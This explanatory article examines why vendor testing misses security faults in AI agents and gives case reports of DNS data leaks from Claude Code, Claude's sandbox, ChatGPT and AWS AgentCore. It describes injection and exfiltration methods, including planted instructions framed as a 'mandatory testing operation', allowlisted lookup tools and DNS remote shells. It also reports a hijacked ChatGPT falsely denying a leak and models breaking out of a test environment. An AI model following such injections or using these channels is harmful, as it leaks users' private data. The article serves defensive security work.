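# Why vulnerabilities are found in production AI agents: vendor testing and outside security research

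## AI agents, their channels and the tests run before release

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read data, use tools and act over several steps. Agents now sort email, repair code, fill in forms and browse the web for their users. Some are released with security faults, and outside researchers often find them before the vendor, the company that builds and ships the agent. It is hard to explain why the vendor's own tests missed a fault, because an agent has many parts and each kind of test examines only some of them.

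A language model alone turns text into more text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, explain that it becomes an agent only when other software supplies what it lacks: at minimum, a memory that carries over from one call to the next, and tools with which to act. That software is the harness. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint paper by three US agencies, has nearly the same definition, a generative model plus "scaffolding software". (The paper writes "super intelligence", the US government's current term, where most people write AI.)

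An AI agent's harness is the software that runs the commands the model requests. It also applies the approval rules, tool permissions and file limits, and handles output. Where nobody checks each step, the harness becomes the security boundary, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*. The article covers the work of Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, who builds AI agents for automated security testing and so has a commercial interest.

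### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types: summarise my inbox and add any new deadlines to my project file.

The harness first assembles the model's input text from the vendor's standing instructions, a description of each tool, whatever the agent has stored about this user, and the request. The model's first output is a call to the mail tool. The harness checks the call against its permission rules (reading mail may be automatic, while sending it needs the user's approval), fetches the messages and adds them to the same text. Then it runs the model again. The next output may be a call to open the project file. If one deadline is in a spreadsheet attachment, the model may write a short program to extract it, which the harness runs in an isolated environment. After a few more rounds, the file has new lines, the user sees a summary in a chat window, and the harness may save a note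 for next time.

The user typed one sentence, but the agent also took in text from everyone who had sent an email, and from the attachment, the project file, the stored notes and the tool descriptions. Even the tool descriptions may be unsafe, since Gertler and colleagues mention attacks in which a tool changes after someone has vetted it but is still trusted. Data could leave in the summary, or through an image in the summary if the chat window loads the image from an outside server, because the address in that request can carry data. The project file may also sync to colleagues, and the short program may have some network access.

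In security, egress means any way data can leave a system, intended or not. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. In the inbox example, a stranger's email crosses a trust boundary when it enters the same block of text as the vendor's instructions.

### Instructions hidden in content

Indirect prompt injection exploits that crossing. An attacker writes instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email, a file or a web page, and the agent follows them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls this agent hijacking. The terminology is still changing. On 9 November, NIST (2026), the US standards institute, issued a draft taxonomy focused on attacks on agents, open for comment until 18 December.

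*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the tool treats the line as an instruction. The article compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Vendors can make attacks less likely to succeed by training a model to prioritize their instructions, marking outside content as data, or filtering for known attacks. David C thinks it quite possible that none of these measures will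 ever eliminate the vulnerability.

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection", distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into producing something forbidden. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), he complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss both, because they see an embarrassing answer as the model maker's problem.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the agent is able to do. If an email tells the inbox agent to forward all password-reset messages to an outside address, but the agent can't send data out, the attacker can at most corrupt its summary. Data theft becomes possible when an agent has all three parts of what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A mailbox supplies the first two, so an email agent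 that can also send data out has all three. Sometimes a single tool provides them all. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public issues filed by anyone, read private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

The trifecta concerns data theft, but an agent that can delete files, change code or make payments can also do damage without any data leaving. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on one product in which text in a bug report could lead a coding assistant to alter its own copy of the code, which then skewed the repair it recommended. David C's rule of thumb, which covers both kinds of harm, is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

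Willison counted more than a dozen production systems with this weakness between April 2023 and mid-2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He says vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data had taken. This repair is sensible and probably the only quick one, but it leaves the injection itself possible, so the product stays safe only as long as the vendor knows about every other route the data could take.

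### Sandboxes and ways out

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's code runs, with limits on the files and the network it can reach. Gertler and colleagues distinguish it from the permission system because the two fail independently. A program can delete the user's work inside a working sandbox if the permission rules allow it, and a strict approval rule does not stop a program that has already escaped the sandbox.

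NIST, NSA and CISA recommend controlling egress (outbound traffic) with an allowlist where possible, meaning a list of permitted destinations with everything else blocked, and a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic. In August 2026, Willison likewise advised running unattended coding agents in a sandbox with restricted egress and keeping passwords and keys out of reach. But when Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research tested a commercial platform for building agents, they found that its container, the packaged environment where agent code ran, had no limits on outbound traffic.

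A harder case is a sandbox whose limits have a gap, and the usual example is the domain-name lookup. Computers reach one another by numeric address, while people and programs use names like example.org. Before opening a connection, a program sends the name to a server called a resolver to get the address. If the resolver doesn't have it, it passes the query along until the query reaches the server responsible for that domain. Whoever runs that server can therefore see which names are looked up, including invented ones that exist nowhere else.

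An attacker who controls a domain can receive stolen data through lookups in the domain name system (DNS), a technique called DNS tunnelling. Code in the sandbox looks up a name that includes a piece of the data, and the lookup carries it to the attacker without the program ever opening a connection to the attacker's machine. Many networks that block everything else still allow lookups, since very little software works without them. Researchers found a route of this kind in the environment where ChatGPT runs code. If a vendor tests the sandbox by trying to load a web page and the attempt fails, lookups may still get through.

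### What an agent remembers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides agent memory into the text currently in the model's context, a scratchpad for the current task, and a long-term store. For security, the important distinction is between memory that disappears when the session ends and memory that persists into later sessions, which commonly takes three forms.

Saved facts are short statements, such as the user's job or preferred date format, which the harness adds to later conversations. Conversation summaries condense an old conversation so that a new one can continue from it. One risk is that a summary can keep a paraphrased sentence from a stranger's email but lose the record of who wrote it. Project files are documents that the agent reads when it starts work, such as progress logs, house rules and notes on how to build the software. Gertler and colleagues point out that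 standing instructions like these are only text shown to the model. They guide the model, but no mechanism enforces them.

A memory write path is any route by which content can enter one of these stores and later return to the agent's context as trusted. An injection in an email normally ends with the session. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says that a planted memory may instead take effect weeks later, in a conversation the attacker isn't involved in. He also says that so far researchers demonstrate the technique far more than criminals use it.

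Shared workspaces and leftover files can act as memory without looking like it, so a vendor's list of memory features would probably include neither. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent, could run in several stages that shared a workspace, and a later stage would treat what an earlier stage had left there as trusted context. On the platform that the IBM team tested, files outlived the container that had created them, so one user might have come across another's data.

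### The tests a vendor may run

Vendors can run six main kinds of test. The timings below follow common software practice, but a vendor may skip a test or run it at another time.

| Test | Target | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation on a fixed test set | One version of a model, often with simulated tools | During development and before a model's release |
| Red-teaming of the model | The model's answers and choices, under attack by people or programs | Before a model's release |
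| Red-teaming of the product | Model, harness, tools, permissions, memory and accounts together | Before a launch or a major new feature |
| Code review | The harness's source code and settings | At each change, before it goes in |
| Penetration test | A running system and its infrastructure, within an agreed time and scope | Before a launch, or at intervals |
| Bug bounty | The live product, within a published scope | After release, continuously |

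A fixed test set gives the vendor a score to compare across models. The test software runs the same scenarios against each version of the model and records the results, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. AgentDojo, the open-source set that CAISI used, simulates office work, travel, the chat service Slack and banking. Each scenario gives the agent a legitimate task and plants an attack in the data it will read while doing it. The attack counts as a success if the agent completes the attacker's task. The set only measures what its scenarios cover, so CAISI had to add scenarios for running an attacker's program, stealing user data in bulk and sending automated phishing emails. The attacks frequently worked in all three.

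In red-teaming, testers act as attackers instead of following a script. Red-teaming a model mostly means trying prompts, while red-teaming a product means using its real tools and accounts to see what an attacker could achieve. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes the firm's own assessment work. The testers first agree on test accounts, forbidden actions and conditions for stopping. They then map the agent's tools, permissions, stored state and connections, and finally set a goal without prescribing a route to it. ZwillGen reports that the mapping alone often shows that the agent can do more than the product team intended.

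Present evidence suggests that the difference between model and product matters quite a lot. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which the same model solved 2% of tasks in one harness and 12% in another. They also cite a preliminary result from an evaluation that OpenAI wrote after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026. In that evaluation, the measured tendency to attack systems outside the assignment could fall more than 100-fold under the production harness and instructions. The figure is the developer's own and comes from a single evaluation, but it is still a reason not to treat a model's score, good or bad, as the product's score. United Nations University draws the same conclusion in its work on harnesses, and *HarnessRisk* (2026) applies it in a benchmark that tests 14 pairings of six models with three harnesses.

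Code review and penetration testing are older than agents and cover the parts around the model. A reviewer can read the rule that permits a command but can't tell from the code what text will lead the model to issue it, which a penetration tester can try to find out. The two methods also overlap in practice. For one of their tests, Eykholt and colleagues had the source code, a diagram of the infrastructure and a separate pre-production copy to attack.

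Bug bounties pay outsiders for each fault they report, which brings in people the vendor would not have hired. Meged, who has collected several bounties from Anthropic, thinks paying per finding also encourages a vendor to treat related faults as separate, closed issues.

### Four ways a fault reaches production

When an outsider finds a fault in a shipped agent, there are four possible histories behind it.

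- The vendor never looked for it. Nobody had listed the channel, so no test covered it.
- The vendor looked, with a test that could not see it. The test may have used a simulated mailbox with no network, or its oracle (the rule that decides pass or fail) may have examined the agent's reply and ignored the traffic leaving the sandbox.
- The vendor knew and shipped anyway, because a fix would have cost too much usefulness or the risk looked small.
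- The vendor had fixed it, and a later change brought it back. Engineers call this a regression.

Each history calls for a different remedy. More red-teaming would not address a risk that management had already accepted, and catching a regression only requires rerunning the old test. Some cases don't fit neatly into one of the four. Anthropic patched each hole that Meged reported, and he then found another way through the same weak point. This is closer to a test that could not detect the fault than to a regression, because the original attack stayed blocked and replaying it would have shown a pass.

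If David C is right that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, every vendor whose agent reads outside content has accepted some of that risk, even if nobody recorded the decision. He advises that a system which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance by cyber agencies from five countries, similarly asks organisations to consider whether something less risky than an agent would do the job.

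Outsiders often cannot tell which history applies. A researcher's report shows that the fault existed on a certain date, but little about what the vendor knew. A reply that the behaviour is intended suggests that the vendor accepted the fault, and release notes may reveal a regression. The vendor's own account is usually needed to tell whether nobody looked for the fault or a test could not detect it. Eykholt and colleagues got such an account by asking the development teams, after the tests, what protection they had relied on. The developers had relied partly on the cloud infrastructure, which already hosted other applications, none of them agents, and which they had assumed was secure enough for the agent.

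## Why a well-funded tester still misses what an attacker finds

A vendor usually has more people and time for testing than an outside researcher, as well as the source code. Several arguments, most of them older than AI agents, explain why this advantage helps less than one would expect. Each can be reduced to a small calculation whose assumptions hold better for some faults than for others.

### One attacker against a large team

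In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagines that a large product such as Windows 2000 has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who defends the computer, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

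If a system has N faults, each with a mean time to discovery of M hours, the chance of finding any given fault in t hours of testing is 1 − e^(−t/M). When t is small compared with M, this is close to t/M, so testing finds about N·t/M faults.

| After one year | Paddy | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Bugs found | 1 | 10,000 |
| Chance of finding any given bug | 0.0001% | 1% |

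Brian finds 10,000 bugs to Paddy's one, but there is only a 1% chance that they include Paddy's. Paddy can use any bug he finds, so Brian must have found that particular one to stop him. At this rate, Brian would need about 69 years for an even chance of having found the bug that Paddy found in his first year. (Anderson's paper prints 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would need 100,000,000 hours a year, ten times what he gives Brian. With the corrected figures, the attacker's advantage is even larger.)

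Anderson assumes that every bug is equally hard to find, which is the weakest part of the model. Suppose the product also has 100 easy bugs that each take only 100,000 hours to find on average. Paddy can then expect to find two bugs in a year, one easy and one hard. But Brian is practically certain to find all 100 easy ones, and if he fixes them before Paddy starts, Paddy can expect to find only the one hard bug. A large budget therefore removes the easy bugs but makes little difference to the hard ones.

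Testers can also improve their odds by concentrating on the parts of the product that matter most for security. If Brian put all his hours into the most security-critical hundredth of the product, and each fault there became a hundred times quicker to find, his chance of finding any given one in a year would rise from 1% to 63%. Anderson considered a similar solution, making the security-critical part small enough that testers can find its bugs, but doubted that vendors would do it because it makes applications harder to develop. He also considered single fixes that remove many bugs together, as when a new compiler eliminates a whole class of memory errors. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is probably a strict limit on outbound traffic, which makes many different injections useless for stealing data.

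He gives less weight to the objection that perhaps only 1% of bugs matter for security. Paddy would then need 100 volunteers to find one such bug a year, but their combined hours would still be only 1% of Brian's.

All this assumes a defender who tests as much as possible. Anderson argues more broadly that many vendors have good commercial reasons not to. In a market where the first product to gain users tends to keep them, he thinks it is rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He was writing about operating systems, but the market for agents may well work the same way.

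### Many attempts at the same fault

In Anderson's model, a tester either finds a bug or doesn't. An injection against a language model is less definite, because the model's output can vary from run to run, and an email that fails today may work tomorrow. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

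With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%.

The formula also shows that a test in which no attack succeeds may prove little if the vendor makes too few attempts. If an attack works 0.1% of the time, a vendor that tries it 100 times has a 90% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who then sends it to 1,000 mailboxes has a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

Independence is a weak assumption because attempts on the same product meet the same model, filters and harness, so if one fails, the next will often fail for the same reason. When that happens, the formula overstates the danger. Suppose one installation in ten has a setting that lets the attack through 10% of the time, and the other nine always block it. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one installation at random and tries 100 times has only about a 10% chance of succeeding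 at least once.

Adaptation moves the result the other way, because an attacker who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt. If the chance is 1% on the first attempt, 2% on the second, and so on, ten attempts have a 43% chance of at least one success, compared with just under 10% at a constant 1%. Defenders can adapt too, for example by suspending an account after several suspicious messages, which may make later attempts useless. Only measurement on a real product can show which effect is larger.

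### Paths through several components

An agent might have 6 inputs that can bring in untrusted content (email, attachments, web pages, shared files, calendar invitations and tool descriptions), 4 places where it stores data, and 8 outputs through which data could leave. There are 6 × 8 = 48 direct paths from an input to an output. Content can also pass through one of the stores, which adds 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 paths. The agent therefore has 240 paths through only 18 parts, and a ninth output would add 30 more.

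Every part can pass its own test while these paths remain untested. For the inbox agent, a tester could confirm that the mail tool fetches messages, the memory saves and returns a short note, and the chat window displays images. An email might still get the agent to save a note that, in a conversation weeks later, leads it to put private data into an image's address. No component malfunctions, and someone responsible for only one would have little reason to try this sequence.

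Testing most of the paths may not be enough either. A vendor that tests 90% of them leaves 24 untested. If each of those has a 5% chance of being open to attack, again assuming independence, the chance that at least one is open is 71%.

The count is rough, too high in some ways and too low in others. Some of the 240 paths won't exist, because the agent never moves content that way. One control can also close many of them: if all 8 outputs go through a single gateway, the vendor can concentrate on testing that. But content may pass through two different stores before it leaves, which adds another 576 paths, and some paths open only for certain accounts or after events in a certain order. More seriously, the count leaves out any outputs the vendor doesn't know about.

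### What a pass rule observes

Even a test of the right path can give the wrong answer. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the problem as telling correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A person has to make that judgement unless someone automates it. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner calls oracles, the means of making that judgement, heuristics that are useful but sometimes lead testers to the wrong decision.

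Suppose a tester wants to know whether code in a sandbox can send data out. The test program tries to send a made-up secret to an outside web address and receives an error. The test passes because its pass rule is "the request returned an error". But the error doesn't prove that nothing left the system, which is what the vendor wanted to know.

A program can get much the same error when a secret has leaked as when the sandbox has blocked everything. The secret may already have left in a name lookup, as was possible from ChatGPT's code environment. The request may have reached the server even though the reply never came back. Or an intermediate server may have accepted the request, returned an error and tried again later.

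Other pass rules have their own gaps:

| Pass rule | What a pass establishes | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reply refuses the attacker's request | The final text was a refusal | The harness ran a harmful tool call earlier in the task |
| The request returned an error | The program got no usable answer | Data left in the request or in a name lookup |
| The firewall recorded a block | The firewall stopped that connection | Data left by a route the firewall doesn't cover |
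| A planted secret never appears in recorded outbound traffic | It did not leave in recognisable form, on recorded routes, during the test | It left in disguise, later, or by an unrecorded route |

An attacker can tell more reliably than a vendor's tester whether an attack worked, because whoever runs the receiving server can see whether the data arrived without knowing which defence failed. A vendor can do the same by planting a unique fake secret and watching for it on its own outside server, but this catches only leaks that reach a monitored destination.

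Running a test more times can't make up for a poor pass rule. For the attack that works 1% of the time, a pass rule that detects only a tenth of the successes gives 100 runs about a 10% chance of exposing the fault, compared with 63% for a perfect rule. If the rule detects none, a million runs will all pass. In Anderson's terms, M is then infinite for this tester whatever the budget, while an outsider who records the right traffic might need an afternoon to find the fault.

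### What duplicate reports can tell

The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain unfound. Suppose two teams test the same agent separately. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, including 5 that the first team also found. The first team therefore found a third of the second team's faults. If it also found about a third of all the faults, the total is about 60 (20 × 15 / 5). Together the teams found 30 different faults, so an estimated 30 remain unfound.

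This method is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next. The estimate is very imprecise with so few duplicates. Three shared faults would have given an estimate of 100, and seven would have given 43.

The method also has a bigger problem, which is that it assumes the two searches are independent. Teams with the same training, tools and pass rules tend to find and miss the same faults. Suppose the agent really has 60 faults, but neither team records the traffic that would reveal 30 of them. If the teams find 20 and 15 of the other 30, they will have about 10 in common, so the estimate is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Having found 25 between them, they will conclude that 5 remain, when the true number is 35. Teams that divide the product between them will find few of the same faults, so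 their estimate will be too high.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied 25,358 valid security reports from the bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, and 6,066 from Firefox's. In stable releases, the versions most people use, 8.63% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and 9.27% of the Firefox ones were reported independently by at least two people. These rates can't be used directly in the formula, because developers fix faults after the first report, which leaves less time for a second.

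Rediscovery was most likely in the first few days after a report, then continued at a declining rate for a long time. Atefi and colleagues infer that only a limited number of faults are quick to find, and that others may stay hidden for a long time. This pattern fits the version of Anderson's model with easy and hard bugs better than his original.

Atefi and colleagues also found that company staff and outsiders report significantly different kinds of fault. In Chromium, the most common type in internal reports was an error in the bounds of a memory buffer, while in outside reports it was the use of an expired pointer. So a capture-recapture estimate based on comparing insiders with outsiders would probably be too high, and one based on comparing two similar internal teams would be too low. Attackers may differ from both groups. The Firefox component that attackers exploited most often was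 relatively rare in outside reports, although the researchers could identify only 18 exploited Firefox vulnerabilities.

### Whether faults run out

A vendor's fixes may not measurably reduce the number of faults left for attackers to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla used a public US vulnerability database to examine four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no significant decline in the rate of discovery as they aged. When he pooled all the data, in a way that he said exaggerated any decline, he got a half-life of about 2.5 years. He could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

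This matters because publishing a fault has a cost: attackers can use it against everyone who hasn't yet installed the fix. Let p be the chance that an attacker would have rediscovered the fault, C_priv the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know of it, and C_pub the cost of attacks after publication. Rescorla shows that disclosure reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

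If p is 10%, for example, the secret attacks would have to cost more than nine times as much as the public ones. He thought they usually cost less.

Like Anderson, Rescorla assumes that every remaining fault is equally likely to be found next. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, the bugs he found were the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla conceded that independent rediscovery was an open question that hadn't been studied enough. The later browser data give some support to both men, since rediscovery is far from negligible but most faults have only one finder on record.

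Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), replied with more careful data on one system, OpenBSD, whose developers had long made security a priority. They went through old source code to find when each vulnerability first appeared. Of 140 vulnerabilities reported over 7.5 years, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant decline. But progress was slow, and the median lifetime of an old vulnerability was at least 2.6 years. Using a model, they estimated that searchers had found 67.6% of the old vulnerabilities by the end of the period.

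The earlier study had no measure of how hard people were searching, so waning interest may account for part of the decline. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

On balance, the evidence suggests that vulnerabilities are slowly depleted, at least in code that stays the same. At the end of the OpenBSD study, 61% of the code was unchanged from the first version. An agent is likely to change faster, as its vendor replaces the model and adds tools. Depletion should therefore be weaker in agents, though nobody in this debate measured it. Rescorla's case against disclosure is also weaker for agents, because much of the harm to the public in his model comes from users who are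 slow to install fixes. A vendor that runs the agent on its own servers can fix it for everyone at once.

### Many searchers or a few

If testers miss faults because they resemble one another, adding different people should help more than adding hours. This argument draws on the theory of software reliability in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999). Each tester chooses different inputs, in effect running the software in a slightly different environment, where different faults appear.

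Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested the idea on 35 public bug bounty programmes on the HackerOne platform. The number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so programmes with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many bugs found. Each researcher found only a limited number in any one programme. Discoveries also slowed after launch, roughly as 1/t^0.4, so the weekly rate after 100 weeks was about 16% of the rate in the first week. Researchers tended to move to newly launched programmes, where easy finds remained.

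These are only correlations, because a large, popular product probably attracts more researchers and also has more bugs to find, which would produce much the same pattern even if extra researchers added little. The data also come from paid rewards, so they probably leave out people who searched and found nothing, and that alone would tie the number of researchers closely to the number of bugs. An exponent of 1.10 is therefore weak evidence that the number of bugs found grows faster than the number of researchers.

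The limit on what one person finds is better supported, and Maillart and colleagues base their main recommendation on it. They advise bounty managers to spend on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well. If they are right, a vendor that sends the same red team against the same agent before every release should expect the team to find less each time, even if many faults remain.

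## Case reports: data leaving through DNS

In 2025 and 2026, outside researchers showed that four AI products could leak data through domain name system (DNS) lookups. Two were Anthropic products, Claude Code and the online environment where Claude runs code. The others were OpenAI's ChatGPT and Bedrock AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service for building agents. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, but they say the vendor confirmed the fault in every case.

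### How a lookup carries data out and instructions in

Suppose an attacker owns attacker.example and has code running in an agent's sandbox, and the code has read the password "k7f3q9". The code looks up the address of k7f3q9.attacker.example. Nobody has looked up that name before, so the DNS resolver has no stored answer and forwards the query to the attacker's server, which records the name containing the password. The attacker receives the password even if the server replies that the name doesn't exist.

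The sandbox exchanges traffic only with its own resolver throughout. A firewall that looks for connections to unfamiliar machines will find none.

DNS tunnelling is slow. Each part of a name between two dots can have at most 63 characters, so the code has to cut the data into pieces and send each in a separate lookup. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company that tested AgentCore, put up to 60 encoded characters in each lookup, which represent 45 bytes of the original data. At that rate, its 220-byte test file of fake access keys needs five lookups, and a one-megabyte document needs more than 22,000. An agent can get around much of this limit by summarising the data first, for example by condensing a long contract to two sentences that tell the attacker what it says.

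Replies can carry data too. The answer to a lookup is normally an address made of four numbers, and the attacker's server can choose numbers that stand for letters. DNS also has a type of record that holds plain text. An outsider can't open a connection into the sandbox, so the code inside has to request instructions, which it does every few seconds by looking up a particular name. It carries out whatever instructions come back and returns the results in more lookups. This lets the attacker type commands on a machine that supposedly has no network access, an arrangement known as a remote shell.

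A DNS reply may be dangerous to an agent even if no malicious program is waiting for it. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026), an article on the technology site TechRadar, covered a July demonstration in which researchers put an attack in a DNS record. Claude Code fetched and ran the attack while trying to fix an error. The code repository it was working on contained nothing malicious, so a scan of its files would not have found the attack.

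### Commands that needed no approval

Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on the developer's computer and can use its network connection. In the version at issue, the main protection against a hijacked agent was the approval prompt. The agent could read files in the current project without asking, but it needed the developer's approval to run most commands.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how a security researcher noticed that some commands ran without an approval prompt, including a harmless one that prints the user's name. The researcher searched the program's code for that command and found it on a list of commands that needed no approval. The researcher then gave the list to Claude and asked whether anything on it could get around the restrictions. Claude picked out four network diagnostic tools, all of which look up hostnames.

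An attack needed only a file that the agent would read. In the demonstration, a source file contained instructions for Claude Code to take a key from the project's settings and use one of the tools to look up a domain name containing the key. The lookup sent the key to the researcher's server, and the developer saw no prompt.

*CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), attributes the vulnerability to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Neither account explains how the four tools got onto the list. They change nothing on the computer, so a reviewer who checked only whether each command could do damage would have approved them. The reviewer would also have had to check whether a command could send data out.

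The model at first refused when the researcher asked directly for the contents of the settings file, and it refused to contact domains that security testers commonly use. It did not refuse to contact an ordinary domain that belonged to the researcher. A red team using one of the standard testing domains would therefore record repeated refusals and might wrongly conclude that the product was safe.

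The researcher reported the fault on 26 May 2025 and proposed taking the four tools off the list. Anthropic rated its severity 7.1 out of 10, which counts as high, and reported a fix on 6 June. Most users received the new version automatically.

Requiring approval for these tools is better than running them silently, but it leaves the decision to a developer who may not be paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that people pay less attention to each prompt as the number grows. A developer could easily approve a diagnostic command containing a long, odd-looking domain name without checking it.

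### Requests that failed after the data had left

The other three products ran code in a sandbox that was supposed to block network access. In each, a request to an outside website failed, but the DNS lookup before it had already gone out.

The error was accurate, since the program couldn't reach the site. A tester using the weak pass rule from the previous section ("the request returned an error") would therefore have passed all three.

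BeyondTrust found the AgentCore leak with a ready-made listening server, which bug hunters routinely use. The server generates a unique domain name and records every lookup for it. Kinnaird McQuade, the company's chief security architect, ran a command in the sandbox to contact that name. The command appeared to fail, but the server had logged the lookup.

The hosted Claude sandbox behaved almost the same way. In *It's Always DNS in Claude's Sandbox*, a researcher at the security company Zenity describes trying several blocked routes before noticing that DNS lookups happened before the filter acted. A web request from the sandbox returned the error "403 Forbidden", but the lookup still sent the researcher's server a domain name containing part of the user's conversation.

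Zenity Labs then built a complete attack around a Google Drive document that looked like a company policy on using Claude. It contained instructions for Claude to carry out a "mandatory testing operation" to confirm that its sandbox blocked outside contact. When the user asked for a summary of the document, Claude copied an earlier chat message into a file in the sandbox and then made the request. Because the attack presented the leak as a security test, Claude might well have taken the 403 error as proof that the test had gone well.

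ChatGPT's case best illustrates how little the model may know about the software around it. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes the environment where ChatGPT runs Python code to analyse data. OpenAI had said this environment could not make direct outbound requests, and Check Point's researchers failed when they tried to connect directly, but DNS lookups still worked.

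The researchers built a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name, described symptoms and received an assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the same assessment. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered confidently that it had not. The same attack worked in an ordinary chat if the user pasted in a malicious prompt, which an attacker could advertise online as a productivity trick.

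When a customised version of ChatGPT calls an outside service through the official route, a warning shows the user the destination and the data, and the user has to approve. Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, a companion article that ends by promoting the company's own products, says no warning appeared in this case because the system did not class DNS activity as outbound sharing. The company also says there is no indication that anyone exploited the fault. This is only partly reassuring, because users whose data leaked would have had no sign of it.

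A model can't inspect the resolver's traffic, so its answer about where data went, including ChatGPT's denial, is at best an inference from what it has read about its environment. A vendor that grades its tests by reading the conversation, or by asking the model whether it leaked anything, would have passed ChatGPT here.

An outside listening server is a much better check and is cheap to run. The tester creates a new name for each run, has the sandbox try to contact it by every available means, and then reads the server's log. If the name appears there, information left the sandbox, even if the program reported an error. The name must be new each time because resolvers store recent answers, so a second lookup for the same name may never reach the server.

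An empty DNS log may mean either that the sandbox blocked the lookup or that the model refused to try it, as Claude Code did with the well-known testing domains. Testers can rule out a refusal by running a fixed program in the sandbox without asking the model. They should test the model's behaviour separately, since a refusal today does not close the channel.

A quicker check is for a program inside the sandbox to look up the address of a well-known outside site. If it gets one, lookups are leaving the sandbox, even if every later connection fails. This would have exposed the AgentCore leak without any outside server. A failed lookup is less conclusive, because an attacker's server can receive a lookup and still reply that the name doesn't exist.

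Vendors have an advantage over outsiders here because they usually control the DNS resolver. They can record every name a sandbox looks up during a test, including names under domains that no tester thought to monitor.

### AWS's decision not to fix AgentCore

AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs code for agents that AWS customers build. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode has full internet access, and VPC mode uses a private network that the customer sets up. AWS originally described sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust published an unusually full record of what followed its report.

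| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports that lookups leave the sandbox |
| 4 September | AWS reproduces the leak |
| 20 October | BeyondTrust submits a working remote shell |
| 22 October | AWS reproduces it and acknowledges the impact |
| 1 November | AWS deploys a fix |
| 17 November | AWS tells BeyondTrust that it has rolled back the fix and is working on a more robust one |
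| 23 December | AWS says it will change the documentation instead |
| 30 December | AWS rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10 and awards a $100 gift card |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April | AWS closes the channel |

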